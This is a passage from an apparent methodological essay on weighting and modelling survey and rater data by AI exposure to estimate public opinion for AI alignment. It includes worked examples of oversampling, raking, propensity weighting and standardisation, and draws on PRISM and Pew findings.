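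Random recruitment has its own bias, because people can decline. All three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, presumably because people who vote are more willing to answer surveys. In Pew's 2026 survey, the response rate was 87% among invited panel members, but 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. If AI users are more willing to join than non-users, choosing addresses at random won't correct for that.

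A German panel shows how much the recruitment method can change measured AI use. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) compares 1,768 people who joined through Facebook and Instagram advertisements with 800 who came from ALLBUS, a survey with random recruitment. Both groups answered the same questions in 2023. Regular ChatGPT use was twice as common among those who came through advertisements. GESIS also measured the gap between the two groups' shares for each possible answer, as a percentage of the ALLBUS share. This gap averaged 37% for ChatGPT use but only 15% across four statements about AI, such as whether it makes life better.

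So the advertisements brought in far too many ChatGPT users, but the opinion results changed much less. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who already have data from an online platform. But four statements about AI are a narrow test, and the two groups might differ more on religion or immigration.

### Screening and oversampling

Suppose AI use has spread until only 20% of a country's people have low exposure to it. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 200 of them, and the margin of error for that group would be about 7 points. To reduce it, researchers can first ask 2,500 people one short question about AI use. They then interview all 500 of the low-exposure people and a random quarter of the other 2,000. The total is still 1,000 interviews, but half are with low-exposure people, and the margin of error for that group falls to about 4 points.

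Each respondent starts with a base weight, which is 1 divided by the chance of being selected. Low-exposure people were certain to be selected, so their weight is 1. Users had a one-in-four chance, so their weight is 4. The 500 users then count as 2,000 people, and the low-exposure group again makes up 20% of the weighted total.

Pew did the same with Asian Americans in February 2026. It invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of its panel, invited other members at lower rates, and then weighted the Asian respondents down to their share of the population. Pew has not published an oversample of people who don't use AI. An established panel could do this relatively cheaply, because it could use members' earlier answers about chatbots instead of asking a screening question.

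Screening a random sample also lets researchers estimate what share of the population is low-exposure. The 2,500 answers come from the same question used in the main survey, so researchers don't have to choose between conflicting published figures.

Zhou and colleagues screened people on Prolific. They turned away some regular users at random, which left 136 people who rarely or never used chat models and 94 who used them at least a few times a week. Online screening is much cheaper than recruiting by letter, but it only reaches non-users who take paid online surveys. Paid participants may also guess which answer will get them into a study, so the AI question should be one of several on different subjects, and the invitation shouldn't mention AI.

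Oversampling low-exposure people makes the estimate for them more precise but the estimate for the whole population less precise, because users become a smaller share of the sample than of the population. An ordinary random sample is therefore better for estimating today's opinion. Oversampling is useful for estimating no-direct-use opinion, which requires comparing users with similar people who don't use AI. In the United States, where 49% of adults use chatbots according to Pew Research Center (2026), a random sample already includes plenty of non-users. Researchers would need extra non-users mainly among young people and graduates, the groups in which users are hardest to match.

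### Weighting the answers back

Many developers already have their data and can't go back and recruit differently. They can still use a post-stratification weight, which corrects an imbalance whether or not anyone planned it:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Eckman and colleagues use this formula to weight people who label tweets. They note that the population shares come from official statistics or surveys, but developers may have to collect the sample shares themselves by asking their raters. To weight by AI use, a developer therefore needs to have asked its raters about it.

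Suppose a survey of 1,000 people in the invented population reaches only 200 from the low-exposure half and 800 AI users.

| | Respondents | Weight | Weighted count | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-exposure | 200 | 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5 | 500 | 44% |
| AI users | 800 | 50% ÷ 80% = 0.625 | 500 | 70% |

The raw result is 64.8%, and the weighted result is 57%, which is today's opinion. Counting only low-exposure people would give 44%, which matches none of the three targets. Weights based on population shares can't produce the two counterfactual targets.

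Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the size of an equally weighted sample that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

= 1,000² ÷ (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640

After weighting, the 1,000 interviews have the precision of 640, so the margin of error rises from about 3 points to just under 4. That increase is small compared with the 7.8-point error that weighting removes.

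The formula also shows how much deliberate oversampling reduces the effective sample size. In the country where 20% of people are low-exposure, interviewing 500 people from each group gives an effective sample size of 735, rather than 1,000, for the population as a whole.

### The cost of too few non-users

The loss of precision grows quickly as the sample includes fewer low-exposure people. In every row of this table, the sample is 1,000 people and half the population is low-exposure.

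| Low-exposure share of the sample | Weight of each low-exposure person | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 | 4 points |
| 10% | 5 | 360 | 5 points |
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 7 points |
| 2% | 25 | 78 | 11 points |

Zhou and colleagues' Prolific sample would be in one of the bottom two rows. The returning PRISM raters are a real example from alignment. Only about 11 of the 530 had still never used a language model by 2025. Weighting those 11 up to half the total would give each of them a weight of about 24 and reduce the effective sample size to about 44. If one of them changed their answer, the result would move by 4.5 points.

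Recruiting more users wouldn't help, because when half the population is low-exposure, the effective sample size can't exceed four times the number of low-exposure respondents. With 11 of them, the limit is 44 however many users the developer adds.

Survey researchers often limit extreme weights. Pew, for instance, trims its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles to reduce the loss of precision. But trimming can bring back the original error. If a developer capped the PRISM non-users' weights at 5, they would count for about 17% of the total instead of half. With agreement of 44% among non-users and 70% among users, the result would be 65.5% instead of 57%. The effective sample size would rise to about 250, making the estimate more precise, but the estimate would be too high.

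Other groups besides non-users are also in short supply. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a panel from the original PRISM raters to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The largest panel they could form had 145 people. AI use was not one of the seven characteristics, and adding it could not have made the panel larger.

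Zhou and colleagues recommend giving non-users' labels and preferences extra weight in AI training data, and they call this a tested approach. As evidence, they cite jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues that lets researchers choose which groups of raters count for more. They did not themselves train a model with extra weight for non-users. Non-users make up under 5% of platform workers, so a developer that follows the recommendation first needs to find more of them.

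### Weighting on several characteristics at once

Low-exposure people are older and less educated than users, so a survey usually has to match the population on age and education as well as AI use. Researchers most often do this by raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time. In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler illustrates raking with blood donors in the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. Men were 53% of the donors in the survey but 46% of donors in reality, so Soler multiplied every man's weight by 46 ÷ 53, or 0.87. The later adjustments for race and age each slightly upset the balance of men and women, so Soler repeated the cycle until every share was within 0.2% of its target.

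Raking requires only separate totals, such as the share of adults who use AI and the share who are over 50, not the share who are both. That makes it attractive for exposure data, since published figures rarely break AI use down by several characteristics at once. But YouGov, a polling company, warns that raking can be a disaster when the characteristics are correlated and the sample is badly unbalanced. Age and AI use are correlated, and samples from online platforms are badly unbalanced.

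To see what can go wrong, suppose that half the invented population is under 50 and that younger people are more likely to use AI and to agree with the statement. A survey reaches the 1,000 people in this table, and a researcher rakes the sample to 50% low-exposure and 50% under 50.

| | Respondents | Count after raking | Correct count | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-exposure, under 50 | 100 | 218 | 150 | 58% |
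| Low-exposure, 50 and over | 100 | 282 | 350 | 38% |
| AI users, under 50 | 500 | 282 | 350 | 76% |
| AI users, 50 and over | 300 | 218 | 150 | 56% |

Both totals and the overall result of 57% are now right, but the low-exposure group is still too young and the users are too old. Agreement comes out as 46.7% among low-exposure people instead of 44%, and as 67.3% among users instead of 70%. The gap between the groups is therefore about 20.5 points instead of 26. A researcher who only wants to measure current overall opinion could use the 57%, but only because age makes the same difference to opinion in both groups. A researcher who wants to use the gap to estimate the effect of AI would start from a figure that is too low.

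Researchers can solve this by treating the four combinations of age and exposure as separate groups and giving each its own post-stratification weight, from 0.5 for older users to 3.5 for older low-exposure people. The effective sample size would be 565, compared with 630 after raking. The weights require the population share of each combination, which researchers can calculate from the census and Pew's rates of chatbot use by age.

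Soler's results suggest that errors within a group can be large. The survey's standard weights make the whole sample match American adults, but they don't guarantee that any smaller group is representative. When Soler reweighted federal employees to match their known age, sex, education, race and region, their estimated support for Democratic presidential candidates rose from 48% to 57%. The same kind of correction changed the estimate for blood donors by only 1 point. Low-exposure people are also a small group within general surveys, so researchers should check their ages and education separately.

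*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* weights its sample of AI users to match the ages and education of American AI users, because matching it to all US adults would have made the sample look more like non-users. Adding the industries people work in to the weights reduced the effective sample size from about 1,800 to about 1,300. A study that also has to weight up scarce non-users already loses precision by doing so, so it should add only characteristics related to the opinions it measures.

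### When the groups become too small

Each extra characteristic divides the sample into smaller groups. With two levels of AI exposure, four age bands, four levels of education and four regions, there are 128 groups. A survey of 1,000 people might include only four low-exposure graduates under 30 across all four regions. If three of them agree with a statement, the raw figure is 75%, but four people are too few for a reliable estimate.

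Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with this in two steps. First, a regression model predicts each group's opinion from its characteristics, using everyone in the survey, and combines that prediction with the answers of the group's own members. In simplified form:

group estimate = (n × observed share + k × predicted share) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of respondents in the group, and the prediction counts as much as k respondents. The model estimates k from how much similar groups differ. If groups typically differ from their predictions by about 10 points, k is about 25. Suppose the model predicts that 48% of low-exposure graduates under 30 agree. If three of the four respondents in that group agree, the estimate is (4 × 75% + 25 × 48%) ÷ 29, or about 52%. If 75 of 100 respondents agreed, the estimate would be about 70%, because the group's data would outweigh the prediction.

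The second step is ordinary post-stratification. The researcher multiplies each group's estimate by the group's size in the population, adds the results and divides by the total population.

Those numbers are hard to find for AI exposure because the census doesn't record who uses chatbots. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* estimates the number of users from census counts for each combination of age and education, and from Pew's separate rates of AI use by age and by education. It adjusts the rate in each combination until the rates reproduce both sets of Pew figures. The paper needed only the users, but subtracting them from the census counts gives the non-users. It left income out of its main weights because it had no measured rates of AI use by income. Including income would have required assuming that it makes no difference to AI use among people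 of the same age and education.

*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post about adjusting surveys, argues that the method is useful mainly because it lets researchers adjust for more characteristics. A complex model that uses the same few demographic variables as raking won't do much better than raking.

Multilevel regression pulls estimates for small groups toward the model's predictions, which is a problem for exposure data because a small group may really be unusual. Young graduates who refuse to use AI, for example, could have distinctive views on technology, work or corporate power. With only four of them in the sample, the estimate of their views would be based mostly on other graduates, other young people and other non-users. The only real remedy is to oversample the group.

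It also gives a separate estimate for each question rather than one weight per respondent. This works for a target distribution made from survey shares, but not for raters' comparisons, which need a weight for each rater in the training loss.

### Characteristics with no published totals

Nobody publishes the share of adults who avoid chatbots because they distrust large companies, and without population totals researchers can neither rake nor post-stratify. Propensity weighting avoids the need for totals. Researchers ask the same questions in the platform sample and in a smaller random sample, combine the two, and fit a model that predicts which sample each person came from. If p is the predicted chance that a person with certain characteristics came from the platform, the weight is:

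weight = (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose the combined data include 400 people who use AI daily and don't worry about privacy, 300 from the platform and 100 from the random sample. Then p is 0.75, and each of the 300 gets a weight of one third. Suppose another 100 people never use AI and worry about privacy, and 20 of them came from the platform. Then p is 0.2, and each of the 20 gets a weight of 4.

Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) tested propensity-score weighting on political opinion in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*. In 2022 the research organization RAND gave the same survey to Twitter users and to a random sample of Americans. The final analysis covered 822 Twitter users and 1,972 people from the random sample. The Twitter users were younger, poorer, better educated and generally more liberal. The weighting model used demographics,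 political ideology, and measures of personality and attitudes to technology. After weighting, the results from the two samples agreed on 25 of the 27 political attitudes in the survey.

This is encouraging, because Twitter users differed from the public in some of the same ways AI users do. But ideology must account for much of this result. Once a sample has the right proportions of liberals and conservatives, its answers on political questions will usually be close to the public's. Weighting also widens the margin of error, which makes any remaining differences harder to detect. And the survey finished before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show whether adding AI use to the model would help.

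In an earlier, less favourable test, Pew Research Center used more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016 to compare raking, propensity weighting and matching. Matching selects the respondents in a large pool who most resemble the members of a representative sample. Propensity weighting was never more effective than raking. Matching did worse than raking unless the pool had at least 3,500 people, and its best improvement was 0.3 points.

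The two results are compatible if the choice of characteristics matters more than the method, which was Pew Research Center's main conclusion. In some studies Pew reviews, weighting opt-in samples by demographics alone hardly reduced their errors and sometimes increased them. In an earlier comparison of nine opt-in samples, the most accurate came from a company that also weighted by frequency of internet use, voter registration, party and ideology. Raking on well-chosen combinations of characteristics is therefore a sensible start for most exposure data. Propensity weighting is worth the cost of a second survey when the important characteristics, such as reasons for avoiding AI, have no published totals.

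Some surveys about AI already weight respondents by a little more than demographics. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers 5,154 adults from an opt-in sample in July and August 2026, weighted by internet use as well as age, education and other demographics. After weighting, 72% had used a major AI tool. Internet use is only a rough substitute for AI exposure, since many people are online all day without using a chatbot. An online survey also has no respondents who are never online, so it can't give that group extra weight.

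### Does exposure explain the difference between samples?

If AI exposure were the main reason that platform samples differ from the public, weighting by exposure would largely correct the difference. The closest test comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys Americans' views on the moral status of AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares 1,510 people on Prolific with 1,099 people recruited through the polling company Ipsos, who all answered the same questionnaire in November and December 2024. The study used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

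The quotas worked for the characteristics they covered, but the samples were otherwise quite different.

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
| Works with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Not religious | 36% | 22% |

The Prolific sample was also more liberal. After Pauketat and colleagues weighted each sample to census figures, the samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific participants had less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 57% in the Prolific sample and 66% in the Ipsos sample. The census weights reduced precision only slightly, leaving effective sample sizes of 1,269 and 1,023, but they didn't adjust for AI exposure.

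Pauketat and colleagues then used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to examine how much of the gap in attitudes could be explained by exposure. This method multiplies the difference between the two samples' averages on each characteristic by the strength of the link between that characteristic and the attitude. The result is the share of the gap that the characteristic accounts for. Making the samples equal on a characteristic would narrow the gap if its share is positive and widen it if its share is negative.

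Their model has two AI measures. "Exposure to AI" appears to mean how often people come across AI products and stories about AI, and "experiences with AIs" is based on a list of experiences that includes having talked to an AI. The last column here adds the two.

| Attitude | Exposure to AI | Experiences with AIs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI has a mind | −27.6% | −4.3% | −31.9% |
| Moral concern for AI | −9.1% | −1.6% | −10.7% |
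| Views on the treatment of sentient AI | −42.0% | −43.8% | −85.8% |
| Caution about sentient AI | +22.4% | −6.3% | +16.1% |
| Support for activism on behalf of sentient AI | −38.8% | −32.5% | −71.3% |
| Perceived threat from AI | +39.4% | −60.0% | −20.6% |

Equalising exposure alone would narrow the gap between the samples on two attitudes and widen it on the other four. Equalising both measures together would narrow the gap only for caution. Belief that AI has a mind averaged 45.6 in the Ipsos sample and 40.6 in the Prolific sample. Giving the two samples the same exposure would widen that 5-point gap to about 6.4.

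Within a sample, people with more exposure tended to attribute more of a mind to AI. The Prolific sample had more exposure than the Ipsos sample but attributed less of a mind to AI, so something else about Prolific participants must have lowered their attributions by more than exposure raised them. Reducing the influence of the most exposed participants therefore widens the gap between the samples. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that researchers couldn't get results like Ipsos's by controlling for exposure or by selecting only low-exposure people on Prolific.

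This may not generalise far. Ipsos recruited through several commercial panels, so it didn't have a random sample of the public either. The measures mix chatbots with robots, films and news. All six attitudes are about AI, and exposure may affect them differently from attitudes to abortion or taxes. The survey also took place when far fewer people used chatbots.

Even so, the study shows that every method of weighting by exposure assumes that low-exposure people in the sample think like low-exposure people outside it. In the running example, suppose 52% of low-exposure people on a platform agree with the statement, compared with 44% of low-exposure people in the population. The raw result would be 66.4%. The usual weights would lower it to 61%, still 4 points above the correct 57%, and the remaining error could not be detected from the calculation.

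A developer can detect this error by asking a small random sample, recruited by post or telephone, a few of the same opinion questions. If weighting by exposure moves the platform's results closer to the random sample's, the weights are probably worth using for other questions on similar topics. If it moves them further away, as it would have for most of these attitudes, the developer needs different respondents.

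## Using exposure as a covariate to estimate opinion with less AI use

Weighting a sample by AI exposure recovers today's opinion. To estimate no-direct-use opinion, researchers also have to predict what AI users would say if they didn't use AI. They usually base this prediction on the answers of low-exposure people who resemble those users. To do this, they include exposure as a covariate, or predictor, in a model of opinion, alongside traits such as age and education. They can then use the fitted model to predict how someone with a heavy user's age and education would answer at low exposure.

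### Predicting everyone's answer at low exposure

This method is called standardisation, and it has four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the answer from AI exposure and background traits.
2. Set exposure to "low" for every respondent and leave their other traits as they are.
3. Use the model to predict each person's answer.
4. Average the predictions over the population.

As a formula:

P_low(y) = Σ P(y | low exposure, x) × P(x)

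Here x is a combination of traits, P(x) is the share of the whole population with that combination, and the sum runs over all combinations. This estimate resembles post-stratification, except that the opinions come only from low-exposure people.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people matches the invented population, and the only trait it records is whether someone has a degree.

| | Low-exposure respondents | Agree | AI users | Agree |
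|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 100 | 64% | 300 | 80% |
| No degree | 400 | 39% | 200 | 55% |
| All | 500 | 44% | 500 | 70% |

At low exposure, the model predicts 64% agreement among graduates and 39% among everyone else. Graduates are 40% of the population, so the estimate is 0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 39% = 49%.

The true figure is 52%. Without direct use, 60% of the users would agree, which is 16 points more than the low-exposure half. Education explains 10 of those points, so the model predicts 54% for users. The other 6 come from something the survey didn't record, perhaps a general liking for new things, and the model attributes them to AI. The effect of direct use therefore comes out as 70% − 54% = 16 points instead of 10. (It is a coincidence that this equals the 16-point gap.)

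The correction still helps here, because today's 57% is 5 points above the true 52%, while the corrected 49% is 3 points below it. But if direct use had added 1 point among users instead of 10, today's figure would be 52.5%, half a point too high. The standardised estimate would still be 49%, since it doesn't use the users' answers, so correcting would increase the error from half a point to 3 points.

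In general, this correction reduces the error only if AI's effect on users is larger than the difference that the recorded traits leave unexplained. The persuasion trials suggest an effect of 0 to 1 point on most policy questions, so the recorded traits would have to explain almost the whole pre-existing gap. Few surveys are likely to record enough traits to do that. Standardisation is more promising for questions on which AI's effect is probably large, such as whether people would confide in an AI.

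A real survey has too many combinations of traits for a table like this one, so researchers use a regression. The regression should let the effect of AI use differ between groups, because a chatbot may influence graduates more or less than other people. If exposure is a number, such as days of use per week, the researcher should also check the predictions at zero against the answers of people with zero exposure, because a straight line fitted mainly to daily users can miss a change of opinion that happens when people first start using AI.

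### Weighting by the chance of low exposure

Inverse-probability weighting estimates the same quantity without a model of opinion. The researcher estimates each person's chance of having low exposure, given their traits, and weights each low-exposure respondent by 1 divided by that chance. In the survey above, 100 of the 400 graduates have low exposure, a chance of 25%, so each of those 100 gets a weight of 4. Among people without a degree, 400 of 600 have low exposure, so each of those 400 gets a weight of 1.5. The 100 graduates now count as 400 people and the 400 without a degree count as 600, as in the full sample. Weighted agreement is again 49%.

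With a single trait and no smoothing, the two methods always agree. They can differ when the researcher has to simplify, and weighting becomes unstable when some kinds of people rarely have low exposure. Here, the 500 low-exposure interviews have an effective sample size of 400, but if only 2 graduates in 100 had low exposure, each of those 2 would have a weight of 50.

Weighting does have one advantage when a developer has an interest in the result. Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, stresses that a researcher can build and check this kind of model without looking at the outcome. The researcher checks whether the weighted or matched groups have the same recorded traits, and so can settle on a model before seeing which way the correction goes. A model of opinion offers less protection, because someone who tries ten versions can see how each changes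 the final figure and keep the one they like best.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. In its most common form it is

estimate = average over everyone of [ m(x) + L × (Y − m(x)) ÷ e(x) ]

where m(x) is the predicted answer at low exposure, e(x) is the estimated chance of low exposure, Y is the person's actual answer (1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement) and L is 1 for low-exposure people and 0 for users. The first part is standardisation. The second part takes the model's errors among low-exposure people, weights them by inverse probability and adds them back.

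Suppose the researcher forgets education in the model of opinion, which then predicts 44% for everyone. Standardisation alone would give 44%. But the low-exposure graduates agree 20 points more than predicted, and the others 5 points less. With their weights, these errors add up to

(100 × 4 × 0.20 − 400 × 1.5 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 0.05

and the estimate rises to 49%. Now suppose the model of opinion is right but the researcher gives everybody a 50% chance of low exposure. Weighting alone would give 44%, but the model's errors average zero among graduates and among non-graduates, so the wrong weights have nothing to distort and the estimate stays at 49%.

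The estimator thus corrects for the recorded traits if either model is right about them, but it can still be wrong because of traits that weren't recorded. Here it gives 49% instead of the true 52% because neither model includes the trait that accounts for the last 3 points, so the name "doubly robust" can make the result sound safer than it is.

### Predicting the whole spread of answers

For a question with a few unordered answers, the researcher can apply any of these methods to each answer in turn. They should average the predicted probabilities rather than assign each person their most likely answer. In the example, assigning the most likely answer would count all graduates as agreeing and everyone else as disagreeing, which gives 40% agreement instead of 49%.

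Shifting AI users' answers back by AI's estimated effect on the average answer can go wrong. This table shows how, for a group of AI users answering on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' answers today | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 3.9 |
| Answers without direct use | 20% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 3.4 |
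| Today's answers, shifted to the right average | 5% | 15% | 30% | 35% | 15% | 3.4 |

(The shift moves half of the people at each answer down by one.)

The shifted answers have the correct average, but only 5% of them strongly disagree when 20% should, and the share that strongly agree has halved even though AI never affected it. Fixing the shifted answers would require changing 30% of them, compared with 20% of the uncorrected answers. Both sets are equally wrong on a distance like Jo's, which also counts how far each answer has to move. A model trained on the shifted answers would make the public look more moderate than it is.

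A common regression for ordered scales can make a similar mistake. It predicts the odds of answering at or below each point on the scale:

log odds of answering k or lower = c_k − β × exposure − γ × traits

The c_k are dividing points between answers, and β is the effect of AI use. Because there is only one β, a positive value raises the chance of answering above every dividing point. The model therefore can't represent AI use making strong opponents more favorable while leaving strong supporters unchanged, as in the table, or moving the two sides further apart. Giving exposure a separate β at each dividing point solves this, as does treating the answers as unordered categories, but both need more data.

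Researchers can check which version they need by comparing each version's predictions for low-exposure people with those people's actual answers. The comparison is especially useful at the two ends of the scale, which have the fewest respondents and are the easiest to smooth away.

### What voters would think if they knew more

Political scientists have made similar estimates for decades, with political knowledge in place of AI exposure. The best-known is Larry Bartels's *Uninformed Votes* (1996), which covers the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. As Bartels explains in *The Irrational Electorate* (The Wilson Quarterly), he compared well-informed and less-informed voters with similar characteristics to estimate how everyone would have voted if "fully informed". Survey interviewers rated each respondent's knowledge on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Bartels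 let the effect of knowledge vary with age, income, religion and other traits, then predicted each person's vote with knowledge set to the top of the scale.

On average, a voter's actual chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the prediction for a fully informed voter. Bartels describes real choices as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin tosses. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better.

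*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) used a similar simulation on policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. Althaus found that surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, partly because people know little about politics on average and partly because political knowledge, like AI use, is unevenly spread between social groups.

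The main criticism is that well-informed people differ from others in more than knowledge. Bartels's model included many demographic traits but left out party and ideology, which are among the best predictors of a vote. When Sekhon reanalysed the data with a method that gives less influence to voters whose choices the model predicts very badly, the effects of knowledge disappeared. They also disappeared with the ordinary method once Sekhon added party, ideology and combinations of traits.

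Bartels left party and ideology out because learning about politics may change which party someone supports, and a model that holds party constant would then miss part of the effect of knowledge. Sekhon accepts that this worry is reasonable. Nobody can tell from a single survey taken at one point in time how much party affects political knowledge and how much knowledge affects party.

Following the same people over time helps. Sekhon compared voters whose knowledge changed during a campaign with voters whose knowledge didn't, after matching them on party, previous vote and everything else in the first interview (several hundred variables in most of the datasets). In the United States, the two groups had different voting intentions in September, but the difference had disappeared by election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference was still there when people voted. Sekhon explains that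 an established democracy gives poorly informed voters enough cues during the campaign to vote as better-informed voters do.

*Rethinking the Role of Political Information*, which the blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011) describes as a challenge to conventional wisdom, also found smaller effects. Adjusting for the bias in one-off surveys often cut the estimated effect of knowledge to between a quarter and a half of its original size. Panel studies may miss slow effects, since a few months of campaign news is little compared with a lifetime of following politics, so these results don't show that knowledge makes no difference. But they are a strong reason to distrust the size of any effect estimated by comparing different people in a single survey. If unrecorded traits inflated estimates for AI exposure to the same extent, an apparent effect of 16 points would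 actually be 4 to 8.

Researchers studying AI have an advantage that Bartels lacked. Political knowledge builds up from childhood, so there is no clear starting point to measure from, whereas long-running panels recorded people's answers before ChatGPT was released. Researchers can control for party, religion and trust in companies as recorded then without hiding part of AI's effect, which removes the dilemma over whether to control for party and ideology for those respondents. About half of American adults also still don't use chatbots, so estimates of opinion without direct AI use can draw on a large group of real people for now, while informed-opinion estimates have to predict how people would vote with a level of knowledge that few of them reach.

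Sekhon's other objection applies fully to standardisation. A survey may show how one voter would have voted if she had been better informed, but it can't show who would have won if everyone had been, because candidates, parties and the news media would all have behaved differently. For the same reason, standardisation can estimate no-direct-use opinion but not no-AI opinion.

### What PRISM shows about raters' AI use

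The closest thing to an exposure covariate in alignment data is a set of regressions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. They read the PRISM raters' 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave and recorded which of about 50 values each rater requested or rejected. For 13 of the values, they tested whether requests varied with how often raters used language models, whether they had used one directly and how familiar they were with them. The regressions also included age, gender, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency and cultural region.

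This table compares the least frequent users in the data (less than once a year) with daily users, for the values where the published results allow it.

| What the rater asked for | Share of all raters | Least frequent users compared with daily users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 22% | 0 points | −12 to 12 |
| Protection from harm | 21% | −2 points | −14 to 9 |
| Answers that are easy to understand | 19% | 5 points | −6 to 15 |
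| Careful, critical thinking | 18% | 4 points | −7 to 14 |
| Not taking sides or influencing users | 18% | 5 points | −6 to 15 |
| Different points of view | 10% | −1 point | −9 to 7 |
| Creativity | 9% | −7 points | −16 to 1 |

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Weekly users were 5 percentage points less likely to ask for it than everyone else (interval −12 to 2).

Only two of the 47 coefficients for frequency of use were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The least frequent users were 7 points less likely than all other raters to ask for fairness and equality (−13 to −2), and weekly users were 8 points more likely than daily users to object to an AI that takes sides or tries to influence people (0 to 17). No coefficient for direct use was significant. Familiarity was significant for one value, guardrails on AI. Among the 144 people who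 clearly wanted or clearly rejected guardrails, those very familiar with language models were 24 points less likely to want them (−46 to −3).

The intervals are too wide for this to show that AI use leaves people's wishes unchanged. The data are easily compatible with a true difference of 10 points in requests for usefulness, which would be a large change in the target distribution, since 22% of people make that request.

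The three measures of AI exposure are also in the same regression, so each coefficient shows the effect of one with the other two held constant. Standardisation therefore has to lower all three together. For usefulness, being very familiar with language models adds 10 points, having used one directly adds 5, and daily use adds nothing. None of these effects is significant alone, but together they make someone with all three 15 points more likely to ask for usefulness than someone at the lowest level of each measure. The published intervals aren't enough to calculate the margin of error for that sum, which also depends on how the three estimates vary together. A developer with the data could calculate it in minutes, and the combined result would be more informative than the separate ones.

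Several other features of the analysis could hide a difference or create a false one. Two people who coded the same descriptions agreed only moderately, and random coding errors make groups look more alike. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also used the data to decide which categories to merge before fitting the final regressions, which tends to make intervals too narrow. They present the work as a way to generate hypotheses. Even a precise estimate of zero could result from two opposite differences cancelling out, if AI use raised demand for something that early adopters had wanted less than other people did before using it.

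Results from ratings are similar. Chen and colleagues tested whether information about a PRISM rater helps predict which of two responses that person will score higher. A model with no personal information got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points (0.26 to 0.85). They added both at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of experience. Exposure could also be useful to a developer without improving predictions of individual choices. If 55% of heavy users and 50% of low-exposure people preferred the same response, knowing a rater's exposure would hardly improve a guess about that rater, but the 5-point difference would still matter for a model trained to match the share of people who prefer each response.

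## Testing the causal assumptions

A model of opinion can fit a survey perfectly and still be wrong about how AI users would answer if they didn't use AI. The survey doesn't record those answers, so the model's estimate depends on assumptions about them, as well as about people who didn't take the survey. Estimating today's opinion requires two such assumptions, and estimating no-direct-use opinion requires four more.

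| Assumption | What it means | Which target needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct population shares | The weights use the true size of each group. | Both |
| Comparable non-respondents | Within each group, people who answered think like people who didn't. | Both |
| No unmeasured confounding | Users and low-exposure people with the same recorded traits would answer alike if none of them used AI. | No-direct-use opinion |
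| Overlap | Every kind of person includes both low-exposure and high-exposure members. | No-direct-use opinion |
| Well-defined exposure | "Low exposure" and "AI use" each describe one clear condition. | No-direct-use opinion |
| No interference | One person's AI use doesn't change another person's opinion. | No-direct-use opinion |

No-AI opinion also requires an estimate of AI's indirect influence, so for that target a researcher can't assume interference away.

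### When non-respondents think differently

A researcher can find errors in the population shares fairly easily by rerunning the weights with a second benchmark. Differences between respondents and non-respondents are much harder to detect, and a small gap in response rates can cause them. Suppose that in the invented population, 4% of the low-exposure people who agree with a statement answer the survey, but only 3% of those who disagree do. Agreement among low-exposure respondents would then be 51% instead of 44%.

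Such a gap is plausible for AI exposure, since someone who avoids chatbots out of distrust for large organisations may also ignore a pollster's letter. One sign of it is a difference in opinion between people who answered at once and those who needed several reminders or a larger payment. If agreement falls steadily as recruitment gets harder, it is probably lower still among people who never answered.

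### Opinions that lead people to use or avoid AI

Confounding is hardest to deal with when the opinion itself affects AI use. On 28 February 2026, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, according to the app analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026), as users reacted to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Claude, whose maker Anthropic had refused such a deal, rose to the top of Apple's App Store, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Pew's survey on chatbot use had ended five days earlier, so it could not capture these changes.

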